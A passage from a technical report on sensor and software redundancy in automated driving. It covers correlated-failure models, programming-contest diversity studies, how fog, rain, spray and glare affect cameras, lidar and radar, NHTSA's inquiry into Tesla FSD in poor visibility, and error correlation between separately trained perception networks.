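- P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)
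- P(B fails, given that A failed) = p + ρ(1 − p)
- ratio to the independent prediction = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p.

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)). The two cameras in the fog example have ρ = 0.09, which many people would call a weak correlation. But the same correlation means very different things at different failure rates:

| Each channel fails with probability | ρ | B fails, given that A failed | Ratio to the independent prediction |
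|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.181 | 1.8 |
| 0.0011 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 83 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 901 |

When failures are rare, the correlation ρ is close to the probability that the second channel fails given that the first has failed. With a correlation of 0.09, adding the second channel therefore reduces the probability of failure by at most a factor of about eleven, however reliable each channel is.

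The correlation is even more misleading when one channel is much less reliable than the other. If channel A misses one obstacle in 10,000, channel B misses one in 100, and B misses everything that A misses, then B is useless as a backup for A, even though their correlation is only 0.1. At the other extreme, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands and never fail together have a correlation of −0.001, which is easy to mistake for zero.

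The ratio can mislead because it depends on where the car drives. If fog made up 5% of demands instead of 1%, joint misses would be five times as common, but the ratio for the two cameras would fall from 83 to 19. It would fall only because each camera would also miss more often, which raises the joint miss rate predicted under independence. The probability that B fails given that A failed is usually the most useful of the three numbers for judging a backup.

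None of them is enough for three or more channels. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the probability of shared failure varies from input to input. In the fog example, three cameras all miss the same obstacle with probability E[θ³], about one in 100,000, and p and ρ alone do not determine that value.

### Tests on thousands of programs

Measuring a difficulty function takes many programs for the same task. Meine van der Meulen, then at City University in London, found them on the Online Judge, a University of Valladolid website that sets programming problems and automatically marks submissions. For *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), van der Meulen had access to more than 2.5 million submissions to about 1,500 problems.

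One of the studies in the thesis, with Julian Bentley and Peter Bishop, measured the difficulty function for a simple physics task, calculating a displacement from a velocity and a time. The study ran 2,529 people's first attempts at the program on all 40,401 combinations of the permitted values. A random program failed with probability 0.186, and a random pair failed together with probability 0.0361, only 1.04 times the probability expected if they failed independently.

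The failures were nearly independent because most of the faulty programs gave wrong answers on almost every input. Some, for example, processed only the first line of input. No input was therefore much harder than any other. The main exception arose because the website carried two versions of the specification. One specified a distance, which is always positive, so 189 programs failed on every negative velocity. Without these programs, the difficulty function was almost flat and the excess of joint failures nearly disappeared.

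Van der Meulen and Revilla analysed 36,123 programs for a puzzle about number sequences (*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, 2008). Each sequence starts with a whole number. If a number is even, the next is half of it; if it is odd, the next is three times it plus one. The sequence ends when it reaches 1. Given two numbers, the program must find the longest such sequence that starts anywhere between them. About a third of the first attempts they classified did not allow for the second number being smaller than the first, although the specification did not guarantee that it would be larger.

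Van der Meulen and Revilla tested how the benefit of a second program depends on quality by taking everyone's first attempt and removing the worst programs step by step. At each step they divided the failure rate of a single program by that of a random pair. This ratio, the gain, is the inverse of the probability that one program fails on an input given that the other failed on it. For unreliable programs, the gain was close to what independence predicts. Once the average program failed on fewer than about five inputs in 1,000, the gain levelled off at around 100. If failures were independent, programs that fail on average once in 2,000 inputs would have a gain of 2,000.

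They repeated the analysis for 60 more problems, bringing the total to 89,402 programs. The average gain was 19 for the least reliable groups of programs, 68 for those that failed on between one input in 1,000 and one in 100, and 135 for those that failed on between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The gains varied very widely. In one problem, which asks for the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the most reliable of the incorrect programs all failed on the number 9,375, so adding a second program of that quality brought no improvement.

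The work also tested Littlewood and Miller's idea by pairing programs written in different languages. In the number-sequence puzzle, Pascal programmers made far fewer mistakes in writing loops than C and C++ programmers, so the kinds of fault did differ. Across all the problems, though, pairing C with Pascal improved the gain by only 13% over random partners, and pairing C with C++ by 2%, so the choice of language evidently had little effect on which inputs were hard.

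These were small programs, mostly written by people in their early twenties, and some people submitted the same correct solution under two names. Removing the worst programs is also only a rough substitute for debugging. The exact gains are therefore unlikely to carry over to a car. The levelling-off is more likely to carry over because it follows from the model, in which the remaining failures become concentrated on a few hard inputs as the easy failures disappear.

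### How realistic are the assumptions?

Nobody draws programs at random from a population, and Eckhardt and Lee acknowledge that few experiments would strictly meet that condition. The important part of the assumption is that the two draws do not influence each other. A common education or textbook does not violate this, because such influences are part of the process and already affect θ, but an accident that affects both teams within one project does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a customer gives both teams the same wrong answer, making both programs fail on an input they would otherwise handle correctly. Each program then has a 10% chance of failing on that input, and the chance that both fail is also 10%. The Eckhardt–Lee formula predicts 1%, so it is too optimistic in such cases.

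Shared testing has a similar effect. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) explains that a project chooses its programs before it tests them, and the programs then change together. Suppose an input has difficulty 0.1, and a randomly chosen set of tests has a 50% chance of exposing any fault that affects it. If each program gets its own tests, the probability that both still fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If they get the same tests, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. Testing improves the pair in both cases, but shared tests make joint failure twice as likely as separate tests do.

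A more serious limitation is that the models describe the average over all pairs that might have been built, but a car carries only one of them. In the displacement study, 76% of the programs were correct, so about 94% of random pairs contained at least one correct program and never failed together. The average joint failure rate of 3.6% came entirely from the remaining pairs, some of which failed on nearly every input. Two particular programs may also never fail on the same input even though the process that produced them makes joint failures likely. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads from two coin tosses, which does not prove that the coin is biased.

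For two finished channels, Littlewood and colleagues give a version of the formula that needs no imaginary population:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(ω_A, ω_B),

where ω is 1 on the demands that a channel fails and 0 on the rest. This is always true, but using it requires knowing how often the two channels actually fail on the same demands. The difficulty function is no easier to obtain, since estimating it would take many independently built versions of the same system. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between channels and cannot simply assume a value for it.

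## Shared physical conditions: fog, rain, spray and glare

The camera miss rates in the previous section's fog example were hypothetical. Real miss rates in bad weather depend largely on how water affects light and radio waves, much of which engineers can calculate. A camera and a lidar both need light to cross the same air, so they are less diverse than they seem. Radar uses wavelengths thousands of times longer, and some conditions that make the other two fail hardly affect it.

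### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that enters it, so the fraction left after d metres is exp(−σd), where σ is the extinction coefficient and is higher in denser fog.

For a camera, the main problem is lost contrast. Less light arrives from the pedestrian and the background, and the fog scatters daylight into the camera, which turns everything the same pale grey. If an object stands out from its background with contrast C₀ at close range, its contrast at distance d is

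C(d) = C₀ exp(−σd).

A lidar pulse has to reach the object and come back, so fog reduces the echo by a factor of exp(−2σd).

A common definition of visibility is the distance at which fog reduces the contrast of a black object against the sky to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the extinction coefficient σ is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, σ is 0.06 per metre. For an object 50 metres away, the camera receives 5% of the original contrast, and the lidar receives 0.25% of the echo it would receive in clear air. These figures assume that fog weakens visible light and lidar light equally, which is a fair approximation because a typical fog droplet, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, is much larger than either wavelength.

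The two percentages don't mean that the lidar is twenty times worse off, because the sensors have different margins to begin with. Suppose that a pedestrian's dark coat has a contrast of 30% with the background, and that the camera's network needs 5%. Suppose also that the lidar can only just detect the same coat at 200 metres in clear air. Its echo weakens with the square of the distance even without fog, so its range in fog is the distance d at which

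exp(−2σd)/d² = 1/200².

The table shows the resulting ranges and which sensors detect the pedestrian in time for the car to stop, assuming it is travelling at 80 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² on a wet road. Stopping then takes about 52 metres.

| Visibility | Camera range | Lidar range | Detects the pedestrian in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 119 m | 70 m | both |
| 100 m | 60 m | 48 m | camera only |
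| 50 m | 30 m | 31 m | neither |
| 25 m | 15 m | 19 m | neither |

At a visibility of 50 metres, the lidar's range is only one metre longer than the camera's. The thresholds are invented, and different ones would change the ranges, but denser fog always shortens both. If the pedestrian is beyond both ranges, a two-out-of-three vote will not trigger the brakes, even if a radar also detects the pedestrian.

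Slowing down would help, since the same car could stop within 30 metres at 58 km/h, but the car must first detect the fog.

The calculation overstates the lidar's performance because it ignores backscatter, the light that fog reflects straight back into the receiver. The lidar may report the fog itself as a cluster of nearby points, and the backscatter makes a weak echo from a pedestrian harder to detect. The camera has a similar problem at night. Light from the car's headlamps must travel out and back to reveal an unlit pedestrian, and it illuminates the fog on the way. Another car's tail lights are easier to see because their light travels only one way through the fog.

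Fog has little effect on car radar over the distances that matter for driving, because fog droplets are much smaller than the radar's wavelength. Car radars typically work at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 4 millimetres, some 400 times the diameter of a fog droplet.

### Rain, spray and snow

A given amount of water blocks less light as rain than as fog because raindrops are larger than fog droplets. The total area that the drops block is inversely proportional to their diameter, so water in 1-millimetre raindrops blocks about a hundredth as much light as it would in fog droplets. Rain affects radar more than fog does because raindrops are close in size to the radar's wavelength, so they scatter and absorb much more of the signal. Heavy rain shortens the radar's range and produces echoes of its own.

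Water on the sensors also degrades their signals. Drops on a windscreen or lens blur parts of the camera image, and drops on a lidar's window deflect its beams. A film of water on a radar's cover reflects and absorbs part of the signal on the way out and again on the way back. The film weakens all echoes by the same proportion, unlike rain in the air, which weakens distant echoes more than near ones.

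Spray, the dirty water that tyres throw up from a wet road, affects sensors both while it is in the air and when it lands on them. Spray from a single lorry can degrade a following car's camera, lidar and radar within seconds. The cloud behind the lorry can hide it from the camera, and lidar pulses that bounce off the cloud create false points that may look like a solid object. The spray also wets every forward-facing sensor and leaves dirt behind when it dries. Wipers clear the windscreen in front of a camera, but a lidar or radar needs its own means of cleaning.

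Falling snow scatters light, and a layer of snow or ice on a camera or lidar can block it completely. Dry snow and ice affect radar less because they absorb much less of its signal than liquid water does, so slush or melting snow on the radar's cover is a more serious problem.

### Low sun

A low sun in front of the car can saturate part of the camera's sensor. Saturated pixels all record the maximum value, so any object in that part of the image disappears. Sunlight scattered inside the lens or by a dirty windscreen also reduces contrast in the rest of the image, much as fog does. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the shaded backs of the vehicles ahead may appear almost black.

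Sunlight also contains the wavelengths that lidars use, and the receiver detects sunlight photons in the same way as those from its own laser. Random fluctuations in the sunlight hide weak echoes, and they grow with the square root of its intensity. Four times as much sunlight doubles this noise, so an echo has to be twice as strong to stand out. Because echoes weaken with the square of the distance, a lidar with a range of 200 metres would then reach only about 140.

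Sunlight affects the camera and the lidar most in different situations. With the sun ahead, the camera performs worst, but only the few lidar beams that point close to the sun are badly affected. With the sun behind the car, the camera has excellent light, but bright sunlit surfaces add noise to the lidar. The two are most likely to miss the same object when it is almost in line with the sun, so glare is a narrower shared cause of failure than fog. Glare has almost no effect on radar.

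### Tests of all three sensors

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested a camera, a lidar and a radar side by side in an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, where they could control the weather. A white Audi Q2 drove towards the stationary sensors from 20 metres away at 15 to 20 km/h. The tests covered dry air, fog with a visibility of about 8 metres, and artificial rain of 16 and 98 millimetres an hour, in daylight and in darkness. An indoor positioning system recorded the car's actual position.

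Each sensor was judged by a different measure. The camera's measure was the confidence with which YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network, identified the car. The lidar's was how widely the points on the car were spread, since a car that shows up as only a small patch has lost much of its shape. The radar's was the number of points that came from the car.

In daylight fog, the camera network's confidence fell sharply and approached its dry-weather level only when the car was close. The lidar lost even more information in fog than in rain, and the loss was obvious even when the car was only 5 metres away. The formulas predict similar losses. A visibility of 8 metres gives a σ of about 0.375 per metre, which leaves 15% of the contrast and 2.4% of the lidar echo at 5 metres. At 20 metres, 0.06% of the contrast and about one part in three million of the echo remain.

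The sensors' performance differed more in rain. In daylight, the camera network recognised the car about as well as in dry conditions, although even light rain changed the images' sharpness and brightness. The lidar lost significant information even in light rain. It normally recorded about 14,000 points on the ground in front of the sensors, but only 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. Sezgin and colleagues attribute the loss in rain to puddles, which deflect the beams, and the loss in fog partly to backscatter near the sensor.

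The radar detected the car with many points in every condition. It recorded the fewest in heavy rain, perhaps because of water on its cover. It also detected the rain, up to about 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. The lidar picked up droplets very close to the sensor too, so rain can produce false points in both sensors at short range. If later processing turned these points into an object in the same place in both channels, the two could outvote a camera that correctly showed an empty road.

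Darkness mainly affected the camera, whose network often failed to detect the car at all, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The test was hard because the car's own lights were the only illumination. Lidar emits its own light, so it complements a camera much better on a dark, dry road than in fog.

The experiment supports the view that radar keeps working in fog and rain, but only for an easy target. The target was a moving car, a large metal object that was never more than 20 metres away. A pedestrian reflects much less of the signal, and a motorway system needs to detect obstacles at several times that distance. The sensors were also stationary and were not exposed to spray from traffic.

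Dirt and damage can degrade sensors for much longer than a rain shower. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) studied lasting degradation of cameras, radars and lidars for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They simulated each type of degradation at three levels of severity, starting with stationary targets. They then mounted the sensors on a vehicle, drove it in scenarios with a second vehicle and compared the data with and without degradation.

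Every type of degradation affected the sensor signals. Road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range and the number of points they returned. The effect on complete driver assistance systems was less predictable. A feature might shut down, perform worse or carry on unaffected, depending on how the system processed the degraded signals and how much redundancy it had.

Stowe and colleagues prepared different samples for different sensors, including sandblasted and tinted acrylic for the light-based sensors and polyethylene panels with epoxy or body filler for radar. This is a sensible way to find out what harms each sensor, since a badly repaired bumper affects a radar behind it but not a camera behind the windscreen. But "high" severity for the camera and "high" severity for the radar would not necessarily occur on the same journey along a dirty road.

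### Average losses and joint misses

Neither set of results shows how often two sensors miss the same object. Each sensor's average loss cannot show this either, for the same reason that testing channels one at a time cannot.

Sezgin and colleagues were close to being able to count joint misses. Their sensors recorded the same car at the same time, and the positioning system supplied its true location, but the team reported averages for each sensor over four runs. A count would also have required a definition of a miss for each sensor, because a network can lose confidence without missing the car, and half the lidar points may be enough to detect it.

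*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, describes measuring dependence between sensor technologies as a problem not yet fully solved. It also shows how much this dependence matters to a safety case. In its example, a car has three sensors and accepts an object only if at least two report it. The hypothetical target is at most one missed object and one false alarm per billion hours.

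Testing the whole system against that target would take about two billion hours of driving without a failure. If the sensors fail independently, each one can fail about once in 650 hours and the system will still meet the target. Tests on the order of 1,000 hours could demonstrate that rate. If all three sensors always fail together, each must meet the billion-hour target by itself.

Berk and colleagues use a statistical model, the beta-binomial distribution, for the cases in between. They divide time into half-second steps and give every pair of sensors the same failure correlation ρ. If p is a sensor's probability of failing in one step, and both p and ρ are small, the probability that the vote fails is approximately

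P(at least two fail) ≈ 3p² + 3ρp.

If failures are independent, only the first term remains, and p must be about two in ten million to meet the target. At that value, even a correlation of one in a million makes the second term larger than the first. The table applies the full model to several correlations and scales the test hours from the two billion needed for the whole system.

| Correlation ρ | Each sensor may fail once in | Failure-free test hours per sensor |
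|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 hours | 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 3 million hours | 6 million |
| 0.01 | 30 million hours | 59 million |
| 0.1 | 260 million hours | 530 million |
| 1 | 1 billion hours | 2 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the requirement on each sensor more than 40,000 times stricter than independence does.

Berk and colleagues acknowledge that independence is questionable, but argue that radar, camera and lidar should be only weakly dependent because they measure different physical effects. They argue that the target for each sensor would then still be much easier than the target for the whole system. At a correlation of 0.01, it would be about 30 times easier, but would still require 59 million test hours, which is hardly more practical than two billion. They also did not measure the weak dependence that they assume.

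Weather also makes it doubtful that a single correlation can describe all three pairs of sensors, because fog makes camera and lidar failures much more strongly correlated with each other than with radar failures. Berk and colleagues note that their model cannot represent some extreme kinds of dependence. A car that alternates between clear air, where all three sensors work, and dense fog, where the camera and lidar nearly always fail together, would come close to such a case.

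They suggest accounting for some of this directly. If a condition such as darkness or dirt disables one of three sensors 20% of the time, the calculation can assume three sensors 80% of the time and two for the rest. Alternatively, the manufacturer can restrict when the system operates, or add lighting and cleaning. These measures work best against known conditions. Tests on a proving ground can measure how rain or poor light affects a sensor, and engineers can then combine the results with the frequency of each condition. But Berk and colleagues warn that such tests capture interactions between conditions only to a limited extent. For example, low sun on a wet windscreen may be worse than either alone.

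Data from cars already on the road would cover far more combinations of weather, but ordinary cars have no separate reference system to show what was really there. Berk and colleagues propose estimating each sensor's error rates from the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the sensors. For instance, if the radar and lidar repeatedly report objects that the camera does not, the camera is probably missing them. The method recovers the correct error rates only if it adequately models the dependence between the sensors' errors, so it cannot replace measuring that dependence.

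At any moment, three sensors can produce eight combinations of "object" and "no object". The frequencies of these combinations must add up to one, so only seven are independent. Even if the sensors fail independently, there are seven quantities to estimate: a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each sensor, plus how often an object is present. The frequencies therefore cannot also be used to estimate a correlation. If fog hides a pedestrian from all three sensors, the data look exactly like those from an empty road.

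### Several cameras with one weakness

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that a human must supervise, uses several cameras but no longer uses radar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving to a camera-only approach in mid-2021 and introduced software at the same time that is meant to recognise when the cameras' performance has deteriorated. The agency is investigating whether this software detects poor visibility and warns drivers early enough.

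NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It also began examining six more incidents that may be related.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency names glare and airborne obscurants, which include fog and dust. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

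Several cameras provide useful redundancy if dirt covers one lens or a passing lorry blocks one view, but much less in fog, because they all see the same vehicle through the same air. σ and d in the contrast formula are therefore the same for every camera. Different lenses or separately trained networks may need slightly different amounts of contrast, but they cannot restore contrast lost to fog.

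Software that detects poor visibility has a similar problem if it relies on the same images, because a foggy road with a hidden car can look much like a foggy road without one. A radar echo with no matching object in the images would at least indicate that the cameras may have missed something.

Simple measurements of sensor data can also be misleading. In the Ingolstadt hall, Sezgin and colleagues found that daytime fog produced the brightest images and the highest overall contrast, although the network had more trouble finding the car. The lidar's echoes were also strongest on average in fog, because so many came from the fog right in front of the sensor. A monitor that treated high contrast or strong echoes as signs of good data would have rated the foggy data best. Sezgin and colleagues therefore combined several measurements for each sensor, including image sharpness, to rate its performance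 as good, moderate or poor.

Tesla has since updated its monitoring software. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. According to NHTSA, the company also said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera's degradation in glare. Using the sensor's raw data could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover detail from saturated pixels or restore light that fog had scattered on its way to the camera.

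In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the distances at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It requested any comparisons of performance before and after the switch to cameras alone, and all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers that document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

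The investigation was still under way in August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that an engineering analysis is required before a recall.

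Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, and the investigation does not compare Tesla's cars with similar cars that also use radar. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. The alleged defect is the failure to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, not the lack of radar itself. Still, the crashes show that ordinary conditions such as glare and dust can make a whole set of cameras fail at once, along with the software meant to detect the problem.

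### Where one sensor keeps working

The evidence for joint degradation is strongest for the camera and lidar in fog, where both the physics and the Ingolstadt measurements support it. Radar should keep working in fog, so it is the obvious sensor to pair with either of them. In daytime rain, the camera and radar may both outperform the lidar, while in darkness the lidar and radar can compensate for the camera. Spray and wet snow are more worrying for a car with all three sensors because they can coat all the sensor covers at once.

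Even when a sensor receives a good signal, its software may miss the object. Radar algorithms reportedly sometimes struggle to distinguish stationary objects from the background. If a car has stopped in dense fog, the camera and lidar may not detect it, and the radar's software may dismiss the car's echo as part of the road. All three channels would then fail together, even though the fog had barely weakened the radar signal. The table describes only the effect on the sensors and does not include such software errors.

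| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Sensor most likely to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast with distance | Loses echo strength twice over and detects the fog itself | Barely affected | Radar |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the glass blur the image | Loses points, and puddles deflect its beams | Loses some range and detects nearby rain | Radar, and often the camera by day |
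| Spray | The cloud hides the vehicle ahead, and dirt covers the glass | False points from the cloud, and dirt on the window | A water film weakens the signal | Usually radar, if its cover stays clear |
| Wet snow and ice | Snow blocks the view or covers the glass | Snow scatters the beams or covers the window | Slush on the cover weakens the signal | None reliably |
| Low sun | Saturates and loses contrast | Extra noise, worst close to the sun or on bright surfaces | Practically unaffected | Radar |
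| Darkness | Depends on headlamps and other lights | Unaffected | Unaffected | Lidar and radar |

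## Correlated errors in separately trained perception networks

Even in clear air, a car depends on its networks to recognise what the sensors record. Engineers can make two networks for the same task differ in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts from a random starting point), their architecture (the arrangement of their layers), or the data they learn from.

| What can differ | Example | What often stays the same |
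|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Training starts from other random numbers | Everything else |
| Architecture | One network has more layers | The training images and their labels |
| Training data | Each network learns from its own images | The types of road, vehicle and weather in them |
| Labels | Two teams of annotators mark the objects | The labelling guide |
| Training objective | One network first learns from unlabelled images | The images themselves |
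| Input | Each network has its own camera or sensor | The scene in front of the car |

### Letters and small photographs

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated …*, measured how much some of these differences matter. They asked whether redundant networks could reduce the amount of test data that a safety claim needs, but their experiments are also a useful early test of independence. They used two public image collections, EMNIST for handwritten letters and CIFAR10 for 32-pixel-wide colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and machine. The networks were very small, with two or three layers that detect local patterns.

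They trained pairs of networks whose training data, architectures and initialization methods were each either the same or different, and ran every combination ten times. The table shows four of the eight combinations. The "both wrong" columns are calculated from their reported average accuracies using the earlier formula, p² + ρp(1 − p).

| What differed | Letters: ρ | Letters: both wrong | Photographs: ρ | Photographs: both wrong |
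|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training run | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Architecture and initial weights | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.66 | 26% |
| All three | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.65 | 26% |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation between errors. Separate training data lowered it but left it far above zero, and statistical tests rejected independence for every combination. With a ρ of 0.71, a network that misreads 9% of all letters misreads about 74% of the letters that its partner gets wrong.

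The lower correlation did not reduce joint failures, because the networks with separate data were also less accurate. They recognised about 90% of letters instead of 91%, and 66% of photographs instead of 72%. For letters the two effects cancelled out, and for photographs both networks in the less correlated pairs were wrong together more often. The reason accuracy fell is unclear, since Gottschalk and colleagues say they trained every network on half the data to keep the comparison fair. Weaker networks may also make more scattered mistakes, as van der Meulen's less reliable programs did, so some of the fall in ρ may be due to lower accuracy.

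In the Eckhardt–Lee model, separately built systems fail independently on any given input. If difficulty were the only source of dependence, the correlation should disappear among equally hard images. Gottschalk and colleagues tried to check this by sorting the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, ρ fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, depending on the combination. In the most confident groups it was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too.

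This does not refute the model, because uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty and the images in each group still varied. But it matters for a car that uses confidence to decide which network to trust. If both networks are confidently wrong, checking their confidence or comparing them may not reveal the mistake.

### Training for different mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the correlation away. Whenever one network got a training image wrong, they added a penalty of

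−log(1 − q),

where q is the probability that the other network gave to the same wrong answer. The penalty is close to zero if the other network considers that answer unlikely and grows without limit as q approaches 1. A weight, λ, set how much the penalty counted compared with ordinary accuracy.

For letters, raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 200 reduced the error correlation ρ to below 0.3, but it also reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. If the two networks were equally accurate, a ρ of 0.3 would mean that both were wrong on about 14% of letters, more than twice as many as with ordinary training. A mild penalty, with λ at 7.5, worked better. It gave a ρ of about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%.

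A network can avoid the penalty by giving a different wrong answer, and with 26 letters to choose from, many are available. When networks miss a pedestrian, there is no different wrong answer to give, because two networks that report an empty road have made the same mistake.

In a larger experiment with five networks, ordinary separate training gave a mean ρ of 0.67. A single network was right on 91% of letters, and a majority of the five was right on only 92%. All five were wrong on 4% of letters. If networks with this accuracy failed independently, all five would be wrong on only about six letters in a million.

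The penalty did little to change this. A λ of 10 raised the share of letters that at least one network got right to 97%, but reduced the share that a majority got right to 90%. With λ at 100, mean ρ fell to 0.43, largely because individual networks became less accurate. The fifth was right on only 39% of letters. Another penalty, which targeted the correlation directly, made it negative but improved the group's results less than the first penalty had.

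### Different views of the same object

The largest improvement came from giving each network a different input. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits by a different fixed angle for each of five networks, then flattened each rotated model into an image. Mean ρ was about 0.25 without any special training.

Some angles made the digits hard to read, and the individual networks recognised only 70% to 82% of them. When the researchers added up the probabilities from all five and chose the most likely digit, errors fell from an average of 25% to 11%. Combining five networks that saw identical letters reduced errors only from about 9% to 8%. All five networks were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the 0.1% or so that their individual accuracies would imply if they had failed independently.

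None of these correlations can be assumed to hold for a car. Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that they do not directly apply to cameras, lidars and radars, which differ more than two views of a digit do. Their networks were tiny and got 9% to 34% of images wrong in the letter and photograph tests. Each image contained one object, whereas a road network has to find many objects and usually gets several chances to detect each one. On the other hand, the same fog can obscure several of a car's sensors at once, a shared cause of failure that was absent from the digit tests.

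In these results, the easiest changes to make, new initial weights and a different architecture, reduced error correlation the least. Even a correlation of 0.25 is high for a safety system, because it limits the benefit of a second network to a factor of about four when failures are rare.

### Object detectors in simulated driving

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors in conditions closer to real driving, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. Nagao and Machida counted a detection as correct if the label was right and the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

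Their measure of shared error, coverage, starts with a list of everything the detectors could get wrong in an image. The list contains every real object and every false alarm that any of the detectors raises. A detector is right about a real object if it detects it, and right about another detector's false alarm if it does not raise it too. For each image,

coverage = 1 − (items that every detector gets wrong) / (all items),

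and the overall figure is the average over all images. A companion measure, certainty, is the share of items that every detector gets right.

Nagao and Machida compared all 21 pairs of seven detectors. Three were versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors. Pairs of YOLO versions had a coverage of about 0.85, meaning that both detectors were wrong on about 15% of items. The best mixed pair, FCOS and SSD, had a coverage of 0.93, so both were wrong on only 7%.

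Greater accuracy does not explain this difference, because the average error rate was about 19% for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n and 20% for FCOS and SSD. These rates can be calculated because a pair's coverage and certainty add up to the sum of the two detectors' individual shares of correct items. When one YOLO detector was wrong, the other was wrong about the same item roughly 77% of the time, compared with 36% for FCOS and SSD.

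However, networks from different families did not always make different errors. SSD and YOLOv5n had the lowest coverage of all 21 pairs, at 0.842, although SSD was also in the pair with the highest coverage.

Adding more detectors brought smaller and smaller improvements:

| Detectors | Coverage | Items that all of them got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 0.904 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 0.932 | 6.8% |
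| 4 | 0.950 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.956 | 4.4% |

If five detectors each independently got a fifth of items wrong, all five would be wrong about only 0.03% of them. Some of the remaining 4.4% may have been impossible to detect, because CARLA labels objects automatically and may label some that are barely visible.

Nagao and Machida also ran one detector, YOLOv8n, on images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. Coverage rose to 0.903, about the same as with two different detectors on one camera. In the digit experiment, different views helped much more than different networks, but those views were at least 20 degrees apart, whereas cameras 30 centimetres apart record nearly the same picture of anything far ahead.

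### Why coverage is not a correlation

Coverage, the share of items that at least one detector gets right, depends on both the detectors' accuracy and how much their errors overlap. Two detectors that are each wrong about 30% of the time, independently, have a coverage of 0.91. Coverage is higher, at 0.95, for two detectors that are wrong on the same 5% or so of items, even though the second adds nothing to the first.

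False alarms can also inflate coverage. Suppose that an image contains ten cars and both detectors miss the same two, which gives a coverage of 0.8. If one detector now also reports ten objects that do not exist, the list grows to 20 items and coverage rises to 0.9, even though the pair still misses two cars and now raises false alarms. Some of the mixed pairs' advantage could come from false alarms that only one detector raises. Counting joint misses separately would be a better way to judge a backup for braking.

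Coverage also assumes that the car can always identify the correct detector. Actual voting rules did much worse. Nagao and Machida scored them by mean average precision, a standard measure of detector performance from 0 to 1. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. Five detectors scored 0.563 when the system accepted every detection, 0.559 when it required a majority and 0.410 when it required all five to agree. The best result in this series was 0.609, from four detectors when at least half had to agree.

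### Error consistency

Researchers who study image recognition usually measure shared errors with error consistency, written κ (kappa), which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy*. It is the extent to which two models are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

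Two models "agree" on an image here if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

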